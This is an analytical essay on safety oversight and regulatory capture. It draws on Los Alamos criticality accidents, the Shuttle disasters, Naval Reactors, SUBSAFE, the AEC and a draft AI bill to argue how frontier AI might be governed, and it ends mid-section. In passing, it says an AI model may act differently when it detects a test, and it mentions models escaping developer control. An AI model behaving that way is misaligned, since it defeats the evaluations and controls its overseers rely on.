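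Louis Slotin took over the group, and Fermi warned him that he had perhaps an even chance of surviving the work. At Oak Ridge he had once spent a weekend swimming in a reactor pool to make repairs so that experiments could resume on Monday, according to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021). On 21 May 1946 he was showing colleagues an experiment with the same ball of plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold up one side of a beryllium shell. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin pulled it apart, probably saving the others in the room, and died nine days later.

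Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, ask readers not to dismiss this as sloppy work. They write that thousands of troops were dying every day in 1945, which put the scientists under immense time pressure, and that nobody could yet predict accurately when a complicated assembly would go critical. Both points are fair about the wartime experiments, but Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and the war had been over for nine months by the time of Slotin's screwdriver experiment. By then haste seems to have become a habit. Slotin's colleague Philip Morrison wrote to a friend about "the usual hasty and not-much planned experiment", in a letter transcribed in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*.

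Two earlier accidents had not changed the habit. In February 1945 an unexpectedly strong burst made some uranium swell and blister. That June, water leaked into a box holding 35 kilograms of uranium and started a chain reaction, which exposed staff to radiation but killed nobody. The group used the same uranium again three days later. Nobody at the time classed either event as what physicists now call a criticality accident.

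The laboratory changed its rules only after Slotin's death. Hutchinson and colleagues list the main new rules. Staff had to run an experiment by remote control unless it would take several independent, improbable accidents at once to make it go critical. They had to predict the critical point from smaller assemblies, add material slowly enough for a person to react, and follow written procedures. Each assembly needed two independent devices that could stop the reaction.

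The new rules at Los Alamos worked because they did not depend on the experimenter's skill, and people still made mistakes under them. In 1952 two people there independently made the same calculation error, skipped the graph that the rules required, and brought too many uranium plates together, but nobody received any radiation. In 1957 an accident with a remotely operated assembly produced about forty times as many fissions as Slotin's and ruined the equipment, but the staff were a quarter of a mile away. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, only one experimental accident of this kind in the United States killed anyone after the laboratory adopted the rules.

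### How NASA came to accept known faults

The Space Shuttle was the only American spacecraft that carried people into orbit from 1981 to 2011. NASA had won support for it by promising frequent, affordable flights, and the White House and Congress then kept its budget tight. Although the Shuttle had no American competitor, NASA still had to keep those promises.

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. But engineers had found that gas had eroded the rings on several flights, and after a cold launch in January 1985 they found that it had got past the first ring and reached the second. NASA nevertheless lowered the joint's official risk rating, and in the month before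 the accident it marked the problem as closed in its tracking system.

In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions and called the process "the normalization of deviance". When a part first malfunctions, engineers treat it as a violation of the design. They analyse it, decide that the craft can tolerate the damage, and fly again while they work on a repair. The next case of damage then looks familiar. If it is slightly worse and the crew still returns safely, that level of damage becomes the new standard for what is safe.

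A run of safe flights is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Challenger was lost on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. If every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of losing the crew, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated Challenger, compared launching with known faults to playing Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board disagreed in its *Report Volume I* (2003), because someone playing Russian roulette knows he might die, whereas NASA's managers looked at one flight at a time and thought each decision reasonable. The board's view is more worrying, since it means that honest managers can follow their procedures and still make decisions that lead to disaster.

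On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. They suspected that cold made the boosters' O-rings seal badly, but they had little test data. NASA officials challenged them for more than two hours on a conference call with 34 participants, to which nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff. Engineers normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but this time NASA asked them to prove that it was unsafe. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one told another to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers then voted without the engineers and approved the launch.

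Thiokol wanted to keep its customer happy, and NASA relied on Thiokol's judgement of the risk. DuPont, with no contract to protect, had been in a much stronger position to insist on caution.

### Columbia and the date in February

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one in ten of the flights for which NASA had pictures. Managers had begun to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem, because it usually meant replacing some heat-resistant tiles.

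They were also under pressure to meet NASA's promise to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. The date came from a 2001 cost-saving plan and was realistic at first, but technical problems used up the spare time. Managers tried to recover it by cutting some inspections and tests, asking staff to work through holidays, and planning a third daily shift. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. One employee told the board that it made no sense "why at all costs we were marching to this date".

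In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of a space shuttle's boosters. NASA had previously classed similar foam losses as in-flight anomalies, but it put this one in a less serious category. Managers set a deadline for dealing with the foam, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

Engineers saw the foam strike on video the day after Columbia's launch and asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing. Shuttle managers cancelled the first request and apologised to the military because the engineers had not used the proper channels. Another team had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, but it needed the pictures to determine whether there was one. Its analysis relied on a computer model applied to a case 400 times beyond the model's validated limits. The engineers noted the uncertainty, but a manager left it out of his spoken summary to the team running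 the mission. The head of that team was also due to help manage the next launch, so a delay would have disrupted her own schedule.

Before the Columbia accident, nobody had tested what foam could do to the front edge of a Shuttle wing. When investigators later fired a piece at a wing panel, it made a hole about 40 centimetres across. NASA could have measured this danger years earlier. A study for the investigation concluded that another Shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew, although managers told the board that they could have done nothing.

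Before the Columbia accident, unlike before Challenger, safety staff attended the important meetings, but they mostly listened and agreed. They depended on the Shuttle programme for money, and NASA had cut their numbers to save costs. In one case a single person held at least three safety posts. After Challenger, investigators had recommended making safety staff more independent, and NASA made many changes, but managers gradually undid them. The flight reviews also needed so many signatures that, in the view of the Columbia investigation board, nobody was really accountable for the decision.

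Vaughan's theory fits both the Challenger and Columbia accidents well, but the Columbia board was not an independent check on it. As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out, she largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two. The board did have its own interviews and documents, though, and the reclassified foam and postponed deadline are on record.

### Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE

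The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, an engineering body with its own budget and reporting line that can refuse to certify work as safe. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical standards for the Shuttle and would be the only body able to grant waivers, which are permissions to depart from a standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Shuttle managers who wanted to fly with damaged O-rings could then not reclassify the damage themselves.

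The board based this idea partly on Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the reactors in American warships. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. His third successor explained to Congress how the office worked in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (Bowman, 2003). The director serves for eight years and holds authority in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. An executive order and later Acts of Congress protect the post, so a fleet commander cannot abolish it. The fleet may operate the ships only within limits that Naval Reactors sets.

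Bowman had a headquarters staff of about 380, and some 50 people reported directly to him. When staff disagreed about a decision, they presented both sides to him before he made it. The board noted that if nobody disagreed, managers were supposed to examine the proposal more critically themselves. Engineers first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then considered cost and schedule. His section heads had worked in the programme for more than 25 years on average, so an engineer who helped design a component might still be responsible for it years later.

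Bowman called safety at Naval Reactors "mainstreamed", meaning that everyone who designed, built or ran a reactor, rather than a separate department, was responsible for it. He also kept a small group of safety analysts, partly to check that the rest of the staff were not getting used to dangers. This is consistent with the board's advice because Naval Reactors was itself separate from the people who wanted ships at sea.

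By 2003 Naval Reactors' reactors had run for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. The Space Shuttle had lost two crews in 113 flights. These machines are too different to compare directly, and a spacecraft has much less room for heavy shielding or spare equipment. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was also not entirely independent of Naval Reactors. The board's executive secretary had worked there for more than thirty years, and several of its support staff had careers there too, according to NR-HA's *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*.

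A good reactor record also does not guarantee a safe submarine. USS Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), a senior Navy engineer explained that a pipe joint had probably failed, seawater had caused short circuits, and the reactor had shut down. The shutdown did not count as a reactor accident, but it left the submarine flooding without propulsion. Ice then blocked the air system that should have brought it to the surface.

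During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, workers used a new technique to inspect 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, provided this did not delay the ship. About 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints across the ship would have been substandard. The Navy therefore had evidence of the danger before the dive, but had put the schedule first.

Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme deliberately limited to keeping water out of submarines and making sure they can surface if it gets in. Every piece of work on the relevant parts must have a signed record, and the Navy will not certify a submarine without those records, even if someone vouches for the work. Three separate offices take part in certification: the programme manager, who must also manage cost and schedule; the technical authority, which sets the standards; and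 the safety office, which audits the work. Any of them can stop the process until the others have dealt with its objection. Annual training includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Over the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Better designs must account for some of the improvement, but SUBSAFE very probably helped too.

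Reviews of SUBSAFE in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat requirements as goals. The Navy noticed this partly because it had just set up a separate office to look for it. Signed records can also be false. In 2021 the former head of metallurgy at a foundry in Washington state pleaded guilty to falsifying tests on steel for Navy submarines. The falsification had gone on for about three decades.

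The third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force before launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches that Aerospace had checked, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. These figures came from an Aerospace briefing. Military and commercial launches may also have differed in other ways, so the checks probably explain only part of the gap.

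### Who could refuse, and at what cost

| Programme | Who could refuse to go ahead? | Who paid for delay? | Could people measure the hazard? | Could staff report upwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford reactor | DuPont's engineers and managers | The Army | Not before the reactor ran at high power | Yes, they went straight to a senior manager |
| Los Alamos experiments, to 1946 | In practice, the experimenter | The experimenter's own group | Yes, with neutron counters | Probably, but warnings changed little |
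| Space Shuttle | Programme managers | The same managers | Yes, but NASA had not done the tests | Poorly, as doubts got lost on the way up |
| Naval Reactors | The director | Mainly the fleet | Mostly, against written limits | Yes, the director heard dissent before deciding |
| SUBSAFE | Any of three separate offices | Mainly the programme manager | Yes, through tests and inspections | Yes, officials had to discuss dissent before certifying |

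Measuring a hazard was not enough to control it. Daghlian had the best information of anyone in these cases, since he had a warning from his counters seconds before the accident. DuPont's engineers did not know that xenon would stop their reactor, but they had left a margin for unexpected problems. Where people can't predict a danger, a wide margin or a quarter of a mile between them and the hazard may protect them better than more careful judgement.

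It mattered more whether the person who could refuse would also be held responsible for the delay. Shuttle managers had to choose between a safer flight and their own deadline, while the director of Naval Reactors could keep a ship in port without missing a target of his own. Slotin had neither a deadline nor a superior who had to approve the experiment, and he had become so used to the danger that he didn't stop himself. SpaceNews reported that Harold Gehman, the chairman of the Columbia board, wanted a permanent process because he did not trust top managers to step in once cost and schedule pressures returned.

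One benefit of single control was that, after Thresher sank, the Navy could immediately limit how deep all its submarines went and then impose the same standards on every shipyard. No yard could win work by skipping the inspections. An AI company that paused by itself would have no such protection from its rivals. A joint project could pause without losing its lead to another American lab, though its leaders would still have to choose to do so.

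But before the Columbia accident, NASA could also have moved the Node 2 launch without losing anything to a competitor, and its managers still treated the date as fixed. Even without a rival, a programme can put itself under pressure through a budget, a promise to Congress or a countdown on a screensaver. The Soviet navy's record shows even more clearly that a single state programme isn't necessarily careful. A reactor accident on its submarine K-19 in 1961 killed at least eight sailors, and an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 in 1985 killed ten people.

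Good safety practice is also possible under foreign competition. Naval Reactors built most of its record during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was building nuclear submarines as fast as it could. Nor does an independent technical authority need a single programme, since one body can set standards for several firms, as it does for the operators of American nuclear power plants. These cases are therefore stronger evidence for giving someone the power to refuse than for merging the labs.

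### What AI cannot yet borrow from the Navy

Naval Reactors could refuse designs because it had standards to judge them by. A metal's strength, a pipe's thickness and the value of *k* mean the same thing in every shipyard. Frontier AI has no comparable standards. Developers have many tests for deception or dangerous skills, but they have not agreed on a score below which a model is safe, or even on whether a good score predicts good behaviour afterwards. An AI authority could not grant or refuse waivers until someone had written the requirements.

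AI models are also harder to test than plutonium, because a model may act differently when it detects a test. Physicists could use a few measurements to estimate where the danger began. AI researchers can't yet do this for loss of control, and a model may gain a new ability between one training run and the next. Xenon at Hanford was a similar surprise because it became a problem only at high power, but it stopped the reactor instead of making it more dangerous.

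Experience would be scarce too, because nobody has spent 25 years working on frontier models. Companies replace their models within months, whereas the Navy plans for ships that may serve for fifty years, so a director serving an eight-year term at an AI authority might have to rewrite the standards several times. Many of the people who knew enough to rewrite them would come from the labs whose work they had to judge.

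Naval Reactors began without settled standards, and Rickover's engineers wrote many of their rules as they learned. They ran a full-size prototype reactor on land in 1953, more than a year before the first nuclear submarine went to sea under its own power. An AI authority could also learn this way if the project gave it time, but it would often have to refuse a model on suspicion, as Thiokol's engineers tried to refuse the Challenger launch. It would most need the final say in those cases, because a manager with a deadline will nearly always ask for proof of danger that nobody can yet provide.

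## How overseers and consortia are captured

An overseer or public programme is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to supervise or fund. This can happen even to an authority with the final say, and it seldom requires a bribe. An official who has spent years trying to make an industry succeed will tend to see its delays as her own setbacks. She depends on the companies for most of what she knows about their technology, she may once have worked for one of them or hope to, and she often worries about the same foreign rival.

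All of this can also be true of an overseer whose judgments are correct. A regulator and a power company may agree that a reactor is safe because it is safe. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought people diagnosed capture far too readily. They wanted evidence that policy had moved away from the public interest and that the industry had intended and caused the move. In practice, the best evidence is the record of decisions. An honest agreement should hold up when independent experts examine the same data, and an honest regulator will sometimes refuse the industry something valuable. It is a bad sign if the regulator hides awkward results or keeps overruling its own technical advisers in the industry's favour.

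### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) already made nuclear weapons when Congress told it in 1954 to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history (Walker and Wellock, 2010), concludes that one agency could not do both. Officials were in a hurry, largely because they feared losing what one commissioner, Thomas Murray, called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

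In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. Commissioner Thomas Murray revealed the panel's doubts the next day. When Michigan's governor asked for the panel's report, the AEC refused because it was an internal document.

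The AEC's own staff were more optimistic than the panel because the companies had promised to run tests. In August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The companies still needed a second licence to run the reactor, but a regulator finds it much harder to refuse a reactor once it has been built. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

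The AEC commissioners overrode their advisers and gave the schedule as a reason, which is fairly good evidence of capture. Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory panel permanent, publishing its reports on licence applications, and requiring a public hearing for every reactor. The AEC disliked all three reforms. It accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to a bill that provided $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor, which the industry badly wanted.

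Anderson's staff also considered splitting the AEC in two but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people. An AI regulator would have the same trouble.

### The emergency cooling tests

As the industry grew between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload rose by about 600 per cent but its regulatory staff by only about 50 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The new reactors were also much larger. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency supply also failed, melting fuel could break out of the containment building. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had properly tested. The AEC nevertheless moved money from research on emergency cooling to breeder reactors.

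In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the original coolant, without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents. They did not prove that real systems would fail, because a real core was 12 feet long and differed in other ways.

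The AEC tried to keep the test results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Power companies were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The agency published interim safety rules in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. News of the tests got out anyway. The AEC then held hearings that lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Afterwards it made small but important changes to the rules.

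The AEC's critics were not always right. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the AEC funded, suggested that the permitted dose of radiation would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. Most radiation experts agreed with the AEC that the risk was far smaller. The agency still proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold, despite the industry's protests, and one utility executive compared its licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition. A fully captured regulator would be unlikely to provoke such opposition from the industry. The AEC's judgement seems to have failed mainly when a safety question threatened the growth of nuclear power.

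James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry that the AEC would stop fighting battles on its behalf and act as "a referee serving the public interest". By then the agency had lost much of the public's trust. Nixon also wanted a single agency for energy research, and the 1973 oil embargo made this more urgent. President Ford signed the law abolishing the AEC on 11 October 1974, and its two successors opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons. Congress had taken about 17 years to adopt this separation, which Anderson's staff had rejected.

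### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

On paper, the AEC had one of the strongest overseers in American history. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had 18 members from both houses of Congress, and no other committee could handle atomic legislation. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Before sharing secret atomic data with another country, the AEC had to submit the plan to the committee and wait 30 days. The committee could see what the AEC was doing and correct or stop much of it.

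The committee used these powers mostly to get more nuclear technology built. Davis (2004) explains in the Congressional Research Service study *9/11 Commission Recommendations* that its members all firmly believed in nuclear power and usually defended the AEC's budget against other committees. In 1956, while the committee's leaders were denouncing the Detroit permit, two of its members introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot reactors as fast as possible.

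The Joint Committee also withheld information from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many nuclear weapons the country had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. He was disturbed by how much influence Admiral Rickover, the founder of Naval Reactors, had over its members. Yet Rickover's friendships with those members probably helped him keep the independence that made his office so careful.

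The committee's members had committed themselves to developing nuclear power, so they needed little persuasion to accept risks in pursuit of it. The nuclear industry did not simply control them. The Democratic majority wanted the government to build reactors itself, which private power companies opposed, and one of those Democrats, Anderson, forced through the 1957 reforms. Even so, by 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year.

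The 9/11 Commission suggested the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing the intelligence services. The model would also appeal for a secret AI project, because a small committee with security clearances is easier to trust with secrets than the whole of Congress. But if its members all wanted to beat China to AGI, they might mainly ask why the project was not moving faster, so at least one other body would need to see the same files.

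### How carmakers slowed pollution controls

Companies can also use joint research to influence what a regulator believes is possible. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to work together to reduce exhaust pollution and to share their patents free of charge. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used the arrangement since 1953 to avoid competing. According to the complaint, they had agreed that no company would install a pollution control before the others were ready.

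The carmakers had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. State law made controls compulsory once the state had approved at least two devices, and in June 1964 California approved four from independent manufacturers. The carmakers then fitted their own systems to their 1966 models.

The automakers settled the case in the autumn of 1969 without admitting guilt, so no court tested the allegations. The settlement, a consent decree, barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and from exchanging certain confidential research. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about what standards the industry could meet. Regulators would have to ask each company separately, and one company's answer could reveal that another's was misleading.

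In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for limiting competition on cleaner diesel engines. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, avoided a fine of about €727 million. The companies had met to discuss a system that sprays a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using more fluid cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the three companies had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required, although they all had the technology to do so.

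To settle the case, all three carmakers admitted taking part, though BMW maintained that the talks had not affected its products. The Commission did not object to some of their other joint work, such as designing a common AdBlue tank nozzle, which saves everyone trouble without limiting how clean any car can be.

Carmakers had a strong reason to hold back together, because once one of them sold a cleaner car, the regulator would know the technology worked and might require it of everyone. Until then, the regulator had only the industry's word for what was possible. AI labs would be in the same position if they agreed on how much safety testing was reasonable. A common minimum would be useful, but a promise not to exceed it would hide how much testing the labs could do. The standards body that three of them are planning should therefore leave every member free to do more.

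A full merger could make this problem worse. Independent manufacturers disproved the American carmakers' claim about exhaust controls, but if a joint AI project told its overseers that a safeguard was impossible, no other American lab would be left to prove it wrong.

### The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles

In September 1993 President Clinton and the heads of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler announced a joint research programme, the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. They wanted a production prototype by 2004 of a family car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of fuel, about three times the usual distance, and cost no more than an ordinary car. The government put in more than $1 billion, much of it through its own laboratories.

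Environmental groups charged that the carmakers had really gained protection from stricter fuel-economy rules. Clinton had campaigned on raising the required average for new cars from 27.5 to 40 miles per gallon by 2000, though he softened the promise before the election. The standard for cars then stayed at 27.5 until the 2011 model year.

A comparison of fuel savings shows why the carmakers might have preferred research to a rule. Over 12,000 miles, a car that gets 27.5 miles per gallon burns about 436 gallons. A rule raising every new car to 32 miles per gallon would save 61 gallons per car. A car that gets 80 miles per gallon would save 286 gallons, but such cars would have to make up more than a fifth of all sales to save as much in total as the rule, and they would save nothing while they remained prototypes that nobody could buy.

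It is harder to show that the partnership kept the standard low. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and from late 1995 to 2001 Congress used its yearly spending bills to stop the Transportation Department from tightening the rules. Petrol was also cheap, and buyers were moving to larger vehicles. The carmakers opposed stricter standards, but they might have won even without the partnership. The partnership probably helped them most at the beginning, by giving Clinton something to announce in place of a rule.

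The research itself can reasonably be defended. By 2000 all three companies had shown diesel-electric concept cars that got 72 to 80 miles per gallon. The National Research Council's reviewers praised the technical progress but warned that the cars would cost too much and that diesel engines might not meet new pollution limits. Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher, argued that the programme's largest effect was to alarm foreign carmakers. Toyota, which the partnership had left out, began selling its Prius hybrid in Japan in 1997 and pushed the American companies to respond. The partnership may therefore have sped up hybrid cars mainly through a company it did not fund. The Bush administration replaced the partnership in 2002 with a programme on hydrogen fuel cells.

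A government could make the same exchange with AI labs, paying for joint safety research and putting off binding rules until the results arrived. The research might well be good, but the labs would have a reason to prolong it as long as possible, so the government should set the date for the rules separately.

### Government shares in AI companies

In June 2026 US officials were considering a plan to take shares in the leading AI developers, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher 2026). President Trump said that the American public could become "a partner with the companies". Under one version OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that let Americans share in AI companies' profits. Officials had not settled how large the stakes would be, though Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 50 per cent. The Commerce Department had recently agreed to give nine quantum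 computing firms about $2 billion in return for shares.

The plan would give the public a share of the profits from a technology that may put many of them out of work. It would also make the government an investor in companies it regulates. If the government owned 10 per cent of a lab worth $1 trillion, and its order to stop a training run cut the lab's value by a fifth, the government would lose $20 billion. If households were receiving dividends from the fund, millions of voters would share the loss.

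Owning shares in a lab gives a government more reason to protect it than taxing it does, though the difference is smaller than it looks because governments already profit from companies through taxes. If a regulator holds one lab back and its customers move to a competitor, the government recovers much of the lost tax from the competitor, but a shareholder in the first lab loses money. A fund that held shares in every lab would have less reason to favour one of them, but it would still lose from a rule that slowed them all.

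The US government both owned and regulated General Motors after the 2009 rescue, when it held about 61 per cent of the company. That year the administration also announced much stricter fuel-economy rules, and the carmakers accepted them, perhaps partly because they needed the government's help. Ownership can therefore strengthen a regulator. But in June 2011 a General Motors car, the Chevrolet Volt, caught fire three weeks after a government crash test, and the safety agency did not tell the public until November. Republicans in Congress accused the agency of protecting the government's investment. The agency denied this, and it may have needed the time to find the cause, but the government's stake made its explanation harder to believe.

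*Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) argues that the fortunes of the administration and the AI companies are so closely tied that neither could disown a failure. It also notes that the White House accord relies on voluntary safeguards and company-led testing. The AEC wanted the Detroit reactor built even though it owned no shares in it. If the government held shares in the AI companies, it would have a financial motive as well as a political one, and that financial motive would be larger if it owned a joint project outright.

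### Anthropic's draft bill

Few lawmakers know enough about frontier AI to write rules for it unaided, and the labs readily help. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

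Under Anthropic's AI bill, independent evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. A lab could pay its own evaluator, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, was stricter on this point. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, a lab could get a captured overseer by choosing the least demanding evaluator.

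Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including in its rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered for the company. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his answer at length. Cimino said that policymakers had asked to see the company's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. The damage thresholds came from California law. He thought a power to halt models needed protection against abuse, but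 agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters could be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. In December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged mistakes and said he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

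Writing a bill that suits your company is ordinary lobbying, but it becomes capture when lawmakers adopt the bill because they can't judge it for themselves. Anthropic's motives are hard to tell from the record. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that Amodei had publicly called for a federal agency that could block a release outright, though the draft fell well short of that. But in 2025 the company had lobbied against a federal bill to stop states from regulating AI, while other AI firms were seeking closer ties with the government (Albergotti 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). In Senate talks it reportedly pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks but opposed giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to block models. This behavior fits a company that feared arbitrary orders more than scrutiny, but it also fits one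 that wanted to keep selling its models.

Publication helped here, as it had with the AEC safety panel's reports. Once outside experts could read the draft, Anthropic agreed within four days to change part of it. The experts had less chance to protect companies that were not involved in writing it. The Next Web points out that start-ups lack the lawyers and security teams to get through heavy certification, so strict rules could favour the largest labs, much as SEMATECH's minimum dues kept small chip makers out.

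### When the state bends a project to its own ends

After the shutdown of Fable 5, Anthropic had some reason to fear arbitrary orders. Officials can steer a technical body for political reasons, as companies can for profit.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) misused its security checks against one of its own advisers. J. Robert Oppenheimer had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which made him powerful enemies, including AEC chairman Lewis Strauss. In June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one to deny him access to secret information, citing his character and his past association with communists. The decision ended his work for the government and showed other scientists that they could be punished for disagreeing. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the decision, saying that the process had been flawed. A joint AI project would need similar security checks,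 and its leaders could also misuse them to punish disagreement.

Officials can also misuse a good rule against the companies it was meant to restrain. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet tighter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department, which had once accused carmakers of breaking antitrust law by holding back pollution controls, investigated whether the four companies had broken it with this agreement. It closed the investigation in 2020 without bringing a case. A department lawyer told Congress that political appointees had ordered the investigation the day after Trump attacked the agreement on Twitter.

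Even the 1974 split has not kept politics out of nuclear safety. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up its licensing and dismissed one of its commissioners. Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC* concludes that the agency's membership, mandate and relationship to the executive changed more that year than in any comparable period of the previous four decades. Some of this may be sensible, since Congress had also asked for faster licensing in 2024. But if commissioners can lose their jobs for moving slowly, they have a reason to approve applications.

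When labs compete, a government has to pressure several companies, and one of them may refuse or sue. With a joint project, it would only need to replace the director. At worst, officials could use the project's AI to seize power. They could also do less serious damage by suppressing an embarrassing safety finding or timing a release to suit an election.

Protecting the director from dismissal would help with this, but it would also protect a director whom the industry had captured. Congress faced the same choice in 1945. According to Davis, the White House turned against an early atomic energy bill partly because it severely limited the President's power to remove the officials in charge. The 1946 law let the President dismiss members of the Atomic Energy Commission for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That kept them answerable to him but gave him no easy way to remove a commissioner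 who had simply come to share the industry's aims.

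## Common safety rules among competing firms

A government worried about a race between AI labs could have them inspect and restrain one another instead of merging them. The companies that run American nuclear plants have done this since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and govern themselves. INPO has a good record, but it had advantages that an equivalent body for AI would lack.

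### Why the power companies agreed to inspections

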